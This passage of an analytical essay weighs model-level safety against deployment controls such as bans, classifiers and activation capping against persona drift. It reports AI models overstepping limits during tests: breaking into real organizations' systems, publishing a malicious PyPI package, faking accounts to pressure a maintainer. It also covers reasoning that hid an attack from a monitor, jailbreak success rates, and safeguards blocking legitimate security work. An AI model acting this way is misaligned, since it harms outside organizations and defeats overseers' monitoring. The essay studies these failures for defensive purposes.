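| 4 | 1 | 1 | Attacker deterred with no extra spending |

When attacks are very cheap, deterring them would cost the defender more than it would save, so the defender spends all the extra money on repair. At an attack cost of 0.25, the defender also spends some on discovery. A defender who could invest only in discovery would face the same 58% chance of a breach, but the expected breach time would be 0.58 units instead of 0.25. At an attack cost of 0.6, deterrence is worth the money, and most of the extra spending goes to discovery. As attack costs rise further, the defender needs less of both.

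Majumdar and Chavan model security breaches, not chatbot misuse, and they chose their numbers for illustration. If their logic also applied to an AI service, identity checks that made attacks more expensive would change how much the company should spend on finding and fixing jailbreaks. In their model, the damage grows for as long as the breach lasts, so even a late repair prevents some of it. Fixing a widely shared jailbreak likewise stops people who have not yet used it, but someone who has already obtained instructions for a weapon keeps them.

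## Harms that depend on the model's own character

Evasion cost measures how hard a service is to abuse, so it is of little use when nobody is trying to abuse it. A model can encourage a lonely user's delusions, or break into a company's computers during a routine exercise, without anyone planning the harm. Other harms involve an attacker but happen where no company screens requests, or too quickly for a company to react. In all these cases, much more depends on how the model itself behaves.

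### Finding the Assistant inside a model

Lu and colleagues looked for the Assistant character in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations over the answers that fully adopted a role, then did the same for answers the model gave as its usual self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

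*v* = *average for the usual Assistant* − *average across the other roles*

An answer's projection onto this axis is a single number that is high when the activations resemble the usual Assistant's. The consultant and reviewer roles score high, while the bard and ghost roles score low.

The axis also affects behavior. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Without the push, it said it was a language model.

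### Which conversations cause drift

Three other AI models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Emotional disclosures caused drift, and so did demands that the model examine its own nature or describe its experiences. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model close to the persona.

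The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis. Drift therefore depends on more than the length of the conversation, and an ordinary question can partly reverse it. In one test, a jailbreak had Qwen pose as a broker of inside information. After several how-to questions, the model returned to its normal range and refused half the time when asked about a fake passport.

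Drift from the Assistant persona does not always lead to harm. Playing an angel moved Qwen about as far from the Assistant as playing a demon did, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Answers near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful. A model's position correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with its rate of harmful answers on the next turn.

In one seriously harmful conversation, Qwen assured a simulated user whose family was worried about them that they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama failed to recognize a mental health emergency and encouraged a user who wanted to leave the world behind.

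*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organizations and found drift in long coding sessions too. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all, so fifteen turns may have been too few to show what happens in coding work. Replacing the earlier part of a session with a summary did not reliably reset the models. But the drift was mostly in their tone and how they described themselves, so it is weaker evidence of harm.

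### Holding a model in character

Lu and colleagues also developed activation capping, which stops the projection from falling below a chosen threshold *τ*. At each affected layer, it changes the activations *h* as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection and *v* has length 1. If the threshold is 5, the formula adds 2 units in the Assistant direction when the projection is 3 and changes nothing when it is 7. The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data, which is close to the Assistant's own average. They applied the formula to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

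Capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. It did not lower overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, the researchers chose the settings by trying many combinations on these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

They also replayed the troubling conversations with capping. Llama now recognized the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. But the simulated users' messages stayed the same, so the replays can't show how a person would have responded to the better answers.

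Capping may need a lot of adjustment before a company can use it widely. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set using English do not transfer to other languages. Capping also leaves some learned behavior unchanged. *Social Priors* (2026) trained models on different descriptions of AI users, which moved the models away from the Assistant. Capping that movement did not change the views the models had picked up in training.

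### What a service can do for a distressed user

A ban makes sense when the user is a danger to others, but a distressed user is the one at risk. Closing the account could cut off someone in a crisis or send them to a less careful chatbot. A rate limit could interrupt a harmful conversation, but it could also stop a helpful one when the user most needs it.

Other outer controls are more promising. A classifier could detect signs of a crisis and then add instructions to the prompt, display a helpline or bring in a trained person. Lu and colleagues suggest using the projection onto the Assistant Axis as a live warning of drift. Like Anthropic's probes, this would add almost no computation, but it would also flag novelists who ask for an unusual narrative voice.

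False alarms matter less when a flag only adds an instruction to answer carefully than when it leads to a ban. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are drifting dangerously, and a monitor catches 90% of them while flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 900 dangerous conversations and almost 50,000 harmless ones. That would be intolerable if each flag closed an account, but an extra instruction does little damage to a novelist flagged by mistake. The model still has to write a good answer after receiving the instruction, so even this control relies partly on the model's character.

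### Claude models that entered real systems

Models have also attacked outsiders whom no user asked them to attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered three organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the two organizations Anthropic had reached by the time of the article had not noticed the intrusions.

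In its September assessment of all four incidents, Anthropic says that each model was looking for a hidden piece of data in an exercise about a fictional target. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them with access. The models ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and each run took 10 to 34 hours.

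In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new uploads, installed it. One machine leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a company's live database.

Ordinary account checks took up most of the session. The model needed an email address to register with PyPI and a phone number to get the address. A criminal could have bought a phone verification for well under a dollar, but the model had no money. It took roughly 1,300 actions before it published the package, using a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Controls designed to make attackers pay can therefore delay a model acting on its own, but this one kept trying for hours where a person might have given up.

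Throughout the attack, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic showed the evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the target was real. The model then mentioned that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. It abandoned the original route to the upload only when a message stated outright that the host was real.

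The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company 69% of the time. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. An unreleased research model stopped by itself after recognizing a real company, but only in 5.5% of replays. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

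Mythos 5 also misbehaved in tests at the UK's AISI, where the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

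*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the explanation that the models attacked because they believed nothing was real. In simulated versions of the AISI test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though Mythos 5 was especially bad.

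These incidents are strong evidence that disposition matters, but weaker evidence that persona robustness does, because no user was pushing the models out of character. The models kept working on their assigned tasks, which were technical, and technical tasks kept Lu and colleagues' models near the Assistant end of the axis. There is no particular reason to think activation capping would have prevented the attacks; the models needed better judgment about when to stop.

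### What would have stopped the attacks

Anthropic thinks disconnecting the test systems from the internet would have been enough. AISI likewise says a test environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. Cutting off internet access is an easy and reliable control for a test, but many useful agents need that access to do their jobs.

Anthropic checked whether its other controls would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Auto mode, a feature of its programming tool Claude Code, reviews an agent's actions before they happen. The offline monitor, a Claude model, reads the records afterward.

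| Model in the incident | Cybersecurity classifiers | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Would have blocked it | 66% | Would probably have missed it |
| Research model | Would have blocked it | 7% | Would have caught it |
| Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked it | 55% | Would have caught it |

The classifiers did best, but largely because they block hacking exercises in general, which is why testers switch them off. The offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's written claim that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. The faulty reasoning that led to the attack would also have hidden it from the monitor.

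Better training would probably have helped too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training on impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure instead of working around the obstacle. Anthropic released the version without the extra training, which employees found more usable, and now calls leaving that training out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training averaged 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

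Newer models behave better than older ones but still take harmful actions. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in normal use because the test software was built to provoke bad behavior. Even so, an operator could not safely rely on the newer models' character alone.

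Anthropic replayed the research model's incident with instructions that allowed the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline.

### Released and stolen weights

Open-weight models run without a company's external controls, and a skilled attacker can often remove their refusals through further training. A robust disposition in these models therefore does more to stop casual misuse than determined misuse.

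Stabilizing a model's character is more valuable for users who mean no harm. Someone who runs a companion chatbot on their own computer has no reason to make it less stable, and no company monitors the conversation for danger. All three models that drifted in Lu and colleagues' tests were open-weight models that people can run this way.

A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to unlock. AISI found this effective in open-weight protein models, but further training by the user may undo it.

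Someone who steals a closed model's weights escapes the same outer controls. The thief can also leave out activation capping, because it is a step added while the model runs. In that respect it is a deployment control, even though it acts on the model's character. Training the model to be steadier would at least force the thief to retrain it. But a group able to steal a leading company's model can probably do that, so preventing the theft matters much more.

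### When a few answers are enough

Greenblatt's case for catching attackers with a weak detector assumed that an attacker would need at least hundreds of requests to make a biological weapon. In reply to his post, a reader objected that AI may become better than any human expert in some dangerous fields, as it arguably already is at predicting protein shapes. A handful of answers might then be enough. States would also have more reason to attack the service, because they could no longer get the same help by hiring experts.

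Greenblatt agreed, but thought this might happen only after AI had already transformed the world. He worried about one exception, a specialized tool that designs drugs, viruses or proteins and does most of the work itself. He suggested that such a tool might have few enough users for a person to check every request.

Bans and later reviews are weak against an attacker who needs only three answers, since the attacker may have them before anyone reviews the conversation. Controls that act before the answer arrives, such as classifiers and human approval, still work. The model's own refusals also work, and they give the other controls more time.

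Suppose monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each attempt immediately, being caught ends the attack, and all the chances are independent. The table shows how an attacker who needs three answers would fare against models that comply with different shares of attempts.

| Attempts the model complies with | Average attempts needed for three answers | Chance of catching the attacker in time |
|---|---|---|
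| 100% | 3 | 14% |
| 50% | 6 | 26% |
| 10% | 30 | 72% |
| 2% | 150 | 98% |

If the model refuses 98% of attempts, an attacker needs about as many requests to get three answers as Greenblatt assumed for a whole weapon, so the weak detector becomes useful again. But the first row still applies to an attacker with a reliable jailbreak, who may have bought it or developed it on an open model where nobody was monitoring.

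### How a steadier character adds to an attacker's costs

Activation capping may both protect distressed users and hinder attackers. In Lu and colleagues' tests, persona-based jailbreaks got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time without capping. If a jailbreak works on 75% of attempts and capping cuts that rate by 60%, the rate falls to 30%, and the average number of attempts per harmful answer rises from 1.3 to 3.3. On a model with no other controls, the two extra attempts cost an attacker almost nothing.

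Harmful answers could cost an attacker much more on a guarded service, for example if a classifier lets through 5% of them, independently of the capping, and the attacker loses an account every 20 attempts.

| | Without capping | With capping |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per answer | 27 | 67 |
| Accounts lost per answer | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Cost at $0.26 per account | $0.35 | $0.87 |
| Cost at $200 per account | $267 | $667 |

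Capping multiplies the attacker's cost per answer by 2.5 in both cases, which adds $400 if each account needs a synthetic identity but only 52 cents if it needs a US phone number. The same improvement in the model's character is therefore worth far more to a company with strict identity checks.

As with other layered controls, the classifier and capping may fail on the same jailbreaks, in which case capping would add less than the table suggests. Lu and colleagues tested three models without the classifiers and bans of a full service. None was a frontier model or used extended reasoning. The jailbreaks all worked by giving the model a harmful persona, and they came from an existing collection, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to the cap. A company could settle much of this by giving red-teamers the same service with and without capping and comparing the hours and accounts they use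 for each harmful answer.

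## Whether research effort is misallocated

Some critics argue that AI researchers work too much on the model and too little on deployment controls. They have a good argument about how misuse happens, but much weaker evidence about how researchers divide their effort.

### The case against safety as a model property

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the argument in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a page that steals passwords. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful part is the page, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, even a model that never wrote anything false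 could summarize true news stories for a propagandist, who would add misleading context afterward.

Some attackers don't need a jailbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor think jailbreaks may be fixable, but they expect people to misuse even a perfectly robust model because it would lack the information to tell good requests from bad ones. Experiments by Jones and colleagues support this view. In them, attackers combined a well-behaved model with a weaker one.

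A company that reviews a whole account knows more than a model judging a single request, because the account may contain hundreds of requests and a reviewer can take time over them. Sometimes the attack has already happened and shows what the user intended, for example when a social media campaign has used the model's text. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think it is far easier to identify misuse afterward than to build safety into the model. They acknowledged in 2024 that developers disclosed too little to show how well such monitoring worked.

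Some safety systems try to infer missing context from the conversation, but an attacker can easily invent a story. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes using facts that are hard to fake, such as a verified identity or employer, together with a classifier that sorts answers by risk. OpenAI's program for security researchers takes a broadly similar approach.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. A model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user does with them. Memorized copyrighted text is another exception. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the subject consented. They still think refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile tradeoff, but refusing to write any emails is not.

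That correction changes the argument, because the model lacks context in both cases and the difference is how much harm a wrongful refusal does. Whether to rely on the model therefore depends on how much harm its mistakes would do, and the answer can differ for each kind of misuse.

The essay also only partly supports the controls that AI companies run. For phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. If funders followed this advice, much of the money would go to defenses outside AI companies rather than to bans or classifiers.

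Narayanan and Kapoor think the belief that safety is a property of the model persists because it is convenient. If it were true, a company could decide whether to release a model by testing it, researchers could apply the technical methods they already have, and it would be fairly clear when a company should be liable. This convenience may well explain some of the belief's popularity, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

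### The case for working on the model

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) agrees with several of these points but rejects the general rule. He argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that developers have to work out which is best in each case. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how much research effort each should get.

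The researcher Aidan O'Gara had earlier made a more specific case for work on adversarial robustness, the ability of a model to behave well under deliberate attack. He argued that misuse could cause a catastrophe and that the models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, did not reliably refuse to help with it. He wanted researchers and AI companies to put more effort into the problem and donors to fund more of the work.

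O'Gara admitted that the field's record was discouraging. Researchers had published thousands of papers on robustness over the previous decade, and Nicholas Carlini, a leading expert, estimated that 90% of the defenses were roughly useless. On CIFAR-10, a simple image-recognition test, the most robust models failed on three of every ten images under a limited attack. But O'Gara saw some progress and thought more realistic tests would bring further progress. He also pointed out that an imperfect defense can be valuable because most people don't know how to invent a new attack.

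The same record could support the opposite conclusion, that the next thousand papers will also achieve little. Greenblatt's plan to use weak detectors to catch attackers began as a reply to O'Gara. In the full version, Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, he judges that monitoring and bans would be considerably easier than making models extremely robust.

O'Gara answered that Greenblatt's monitors are themselves AI models, which attackers can also fool. If a company couldn't trust them, people would have to read everything. He estimated the cost of this for a $20-a-month chatbot subscription. A subscriber who sends 300 requests a month, each taking 15 seconds to check, needs 75 minutes of a reviewer's time. That costs $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15 an hour, nearly the whole subscription. A monitor that could safely dismiss 99% of requests would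 reduce the cost to between 6 and 19 cents.

Greenblatt agreed that more robust monitors would help considerably, but thought their existing robustness would probably be enough. Under his plan, attackers can't see the monitors' decisions, so they can't find a way through by trial and error.

When Greenblatt and O'Gara had this exchange, nobody had publicly built or tested such a system. Anthropic has since built several parts of it, and the results give some support to both of them. The classifiers made Claude much harder to jailbreak without making the main model more robust, as Greenblatt would have expected. But Anthropic trained those classifiers partly on rewritten jailbreaks, which is close to the adversarial training O'Gara recommended. Research on robustness can therefore improve deployment controls as well as a model's disposition.

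Both O'Gara and Redwood Research acknowledge that their approaches don't protect open-weight models.

This limitation matters a great deal to Narayanan and Kapoor's current position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favor a broad portfolio of defenses in which alignment is only one part and resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, is the most neglected. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make both refusals and account bans less valuable. Their position therefore mainly supports strengthening defenses in the rest of society, and only weakly supports moving money from training to deployment controls.

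### Studies of published research

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what researchers work on. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability and used a language model to sort them into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts.

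The companies' safety research focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation, which mostly happen before release. Strauss and colleagues used two chat models to classify the testing papers. The models classified only about 15% to 35% as dealing substantively with systems already in use, but left many papers unclassified.

The researchers also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords related to high-risk uses. The table credits each organization with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

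| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together, these subjects account for 6% of the university papers and 4% of the company papers. The 4% is a share of everything the companies published on generative AI, not just their safety research. By the same adjusted count, the companies published about 255 safety papers. If all 67 of their papers on high-risk subjects were safety papers, they would make up 26% of that total. The true figure is lower because the keyword search also found papers that were not about safety.

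Strauss and colleagues also argue that companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of the model's personality. Researchers have traditionally studied it as a statistical problem, such as a hiring tool that makes more mistakes about one group than another. If interest in character were displacing that work, the shift would support the critics, but Strauss and colleagues base their claim on a few examples, not a count. One of those examples, *Values in the Wild*, analyzes real conversations, so the same project can study both a model's character and its use.

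*Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the study. It covers the same papers up to the same end date, so the figures predate Fable 5, the second generation of Constitutional Classifiers and the recent growth in account bans.

An older count shows a similar concentration. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were about improving how models learn from human feedback, 24% about understanding models' internal workings, 13% about robustness and 11% about safety evaluations. No other category exceeded 4%. But they deliberately excluded work on reducing the risks of systems already deployed, so their results can't show that companies neglected it.

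### What the counts leave out

These studies mostly do not use "deployment" to mean bans, identity checks or rate limits. Strauss and colleagues' category for deployment risks covers flattery, addictiveness and the use of models for fraud. They put research on protecting systems from "misuse by bad actors" under privacy and security, and none of their keywords for high-risk subjects refers to bans, identity checks or rate limits. The number of papers on account bans could therefore double without changing the 4%.

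Some of the neglected subjects concern the model's character. Only six company papers dealt with behavior such as flattery and persuasion, and no paper from either group covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. More research on these subjects would help protect the distressed users whom bans and rate limits serve badly. It would count as deployment research in the study, though much of it would be about persona robustness.

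The critics' strongest evidence seems to be that Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering. None of the four is about stopping people from misusing a chat model. Two are about reviewing advertisements on Google, one is about open-source software communities, and one is about toxic posts. The four also don't include Anthropic's first paper on Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, which is exactly the kind of work the critics want. The search either missed it or put it in another category.

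Companies also have good reasons to keep this work secret. Delaney and colleagues expect much robustness research to stay unpublished because it could help attackers. The same concern applies at least as strongly to the signals a company uses to link accounts, because an attacker who knew those signals could change them.

Most importantly, paper counts don't measure how a company allocates its resources. A company might have 100 researchers who publish 50 papers a year and 300 enforcement staff who publish none. A study of its papers would suggest that it does nothing about enforcement, even though three-quarters of these employees work on it.

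Much alignment research is meant to prevent failures that happen without anyone misusing the model, such as the Claude models' attacks on real companies during tests. For that reason alone, a developer might reasonably spend more on alignment than on bans.

### How to tell whether a developer overinvests

A developer overinvests in training if its next dollar would do more good if spent on deployment controls. Training's share of the budget doesn't show whether this is the case, because one kind of work may need more money than the other.

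Suppose a developer spends $90 million a year on training against misuse and $10 million on controls. These numbers are invented. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns, so the harm prevented, in millions of dollars, grows with the square root of the spending *x*:

*harm prevented* = *k*√*x*

The next $1 million then prevents about *k*/(2√*x*). Suppose *k* is 40 for training, while for controls it could be either 10 or 20.

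| *k* for controls | Harm prevented by the next $1 million on training | Harm prevented by the next $1 million on controls | Best split of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.1 million | $1.6 million | $94 million for training, $6 million for controls |
| 20 | $2.1 million | $3.2 million | $80 million for training, $20 million for controls |

The same nine-to-one split gives too little to training if *k* is 10 and too much if *k* is 20. An outsider who knew the whole budget but not the values of *k* could not tell which mistake the developer was making.

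A developer could get much of the missing information from an experiment. It would choose an improvement in training and an improvement in controls that cost the same. Separate red teams would then attack four versions of the service: one with neither improvement, one with only the training improvement, one with only the controls improvement, and one with both. The developer would compare the hours and accounts each team needed, and count how many harmless requests each version refused. Results from the version with both improvements would show whether they strengthen each other or fail on the same attacks. The developer would also need to know how many banned attackers return, and how soon, to judge how well bans work.

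Most published figures don't measure what is needed to judge whether research effort is misallocated. Anthropic's early test of Claude with and without classifiers shows the benefit of having classifiers, but not how much a developer would gain by improving the ones it already has. The number of bans doesn't show how many attackers gave up.

### What leading developers are doing

Anthropic's recent work addresses safety outside the model as well as within it. According to the company's *Alignment* page, the team that develops Claude's "ideal persona" also works on the safety structures around the models. Anthropic said in 2025 that a separate Safeguards team includes specialists in enforcement and threat intelligence.

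That team now publishes some of its research. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prompts Claude after each answer to assess the safety of the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. It takes little additional compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

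On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show how much misuse both would miss. But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. They also expect it to improve as the models do, which would make it even harder to separate spending on models from spending on deployment controls.

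Anthropic has also invested in testing its classifiers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. It built an automated red-teaming system, compared it with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers, and considered the goal met in October, almost three months early.

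The September threat report covers enforcement in seven areas of harm. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found none of the reported misuse on Fable or Mythos-class models. This is what we would expect if the stricter safeguards on those models worked. But the models were also new, and the company chose the cases because they were notable. Even if the safeguards did reduce misuse, we can't tell from the report how much of the reduction came from the classifiers and how much from the models' training.

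Askell and colleagues advise Claude that it need not be the last line of defense. This advice would be reckless at a company with no other safeguards, so it suggests that Anthropic does not treat safety purely as a property of the model.

This evidence shows that Anthropic is active, but not how much it spends on each kind of work. Most of it also comes from Anthropic itself. OpenAI's emphasis on system-level safeguards for GPT-5.6 is some further evidence against the claim that research effort is misallocated.

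The charge that research effort is misallocated is more plausible for developers with obvious gaps in their defenses. The strongest systems on FAR.AI's leaderboard use layered defenses, whereas Google's and SpaceXAI's services blocked none of the plain cyber requests before the model could answer. A company with no filter on a dangerous subject would probably gain more from adding a basic one than from slightly better training.

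### Incentives that could skew the work

University researchers may study models even if they think bans matter more, because models are easier for them to access. They can download an open-weight model and test its character on their own computers, but only the company that runs a service can see its users' histories, its records of safety incidents and the effects of its bans. The charge of misallocation is stronger against public research than against the leading companies' spending, because outsiders can't do much of the neglected work.

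Strauss and colleagues want AI companies to share privacy-protected records of how their systems are used. Verified academics would get limited samples, auditors would get more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. They compare this to how American banks must report suspicious transactions and are legally protected from being sued over those reports. AI companies would need similar protection, since the records could expose them to lawsuits. Outside researchers could use such records to study how quickly banned users return.

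Research on the model itself is also easier to publish than research on deployment controls. When a paper reports a method that lowers the success rate of jailbreaks on an open model, other researchers can check the result. A good method for linking an attacker's accounts is hard to check without the company's data, and it may stop working once attackers read about it. Company papers average 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers, so the subjects companies choose to publish on can influence what other researchers study.

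Training has an advantage inside a company because it can improve the product. Delaney and colleagues cite learning from human feedback, which researchers first developed for safety and which also made chatbots much more helpful. Bans and identity checks bring in little revenue. But Greenblatt pointed out that serious misuse would threaten an AI company's commercial success, which gives the company a selfish reason to pay for whatever prevents misuse.

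Much of the harm from misuse falls on victims rather than AI companies, so a company may spend too little on both training and controls. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers should bear some of the cost of this harm, but see no legal tool that would make them do so.

The burden of a false positive also falls largely on other people. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, the engineer would have had to show an ID, give up any exemption from data retention and wait several business days, with no guarantee of approval. The engineer complained that criminals can use open models with the safeguards removed, without asking anyone.

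This is one angry user's account, but it describes a real weakness in a company's incentives. Anthropic might lose a subscription over the incident, while the product's users would suffer if the flaw remained. A company in this position has too little reason to make its classifiers precise or to approve honest applicants quickly. Both would cost money and count as spending on deployment controls, though neither would stop any more attackers.
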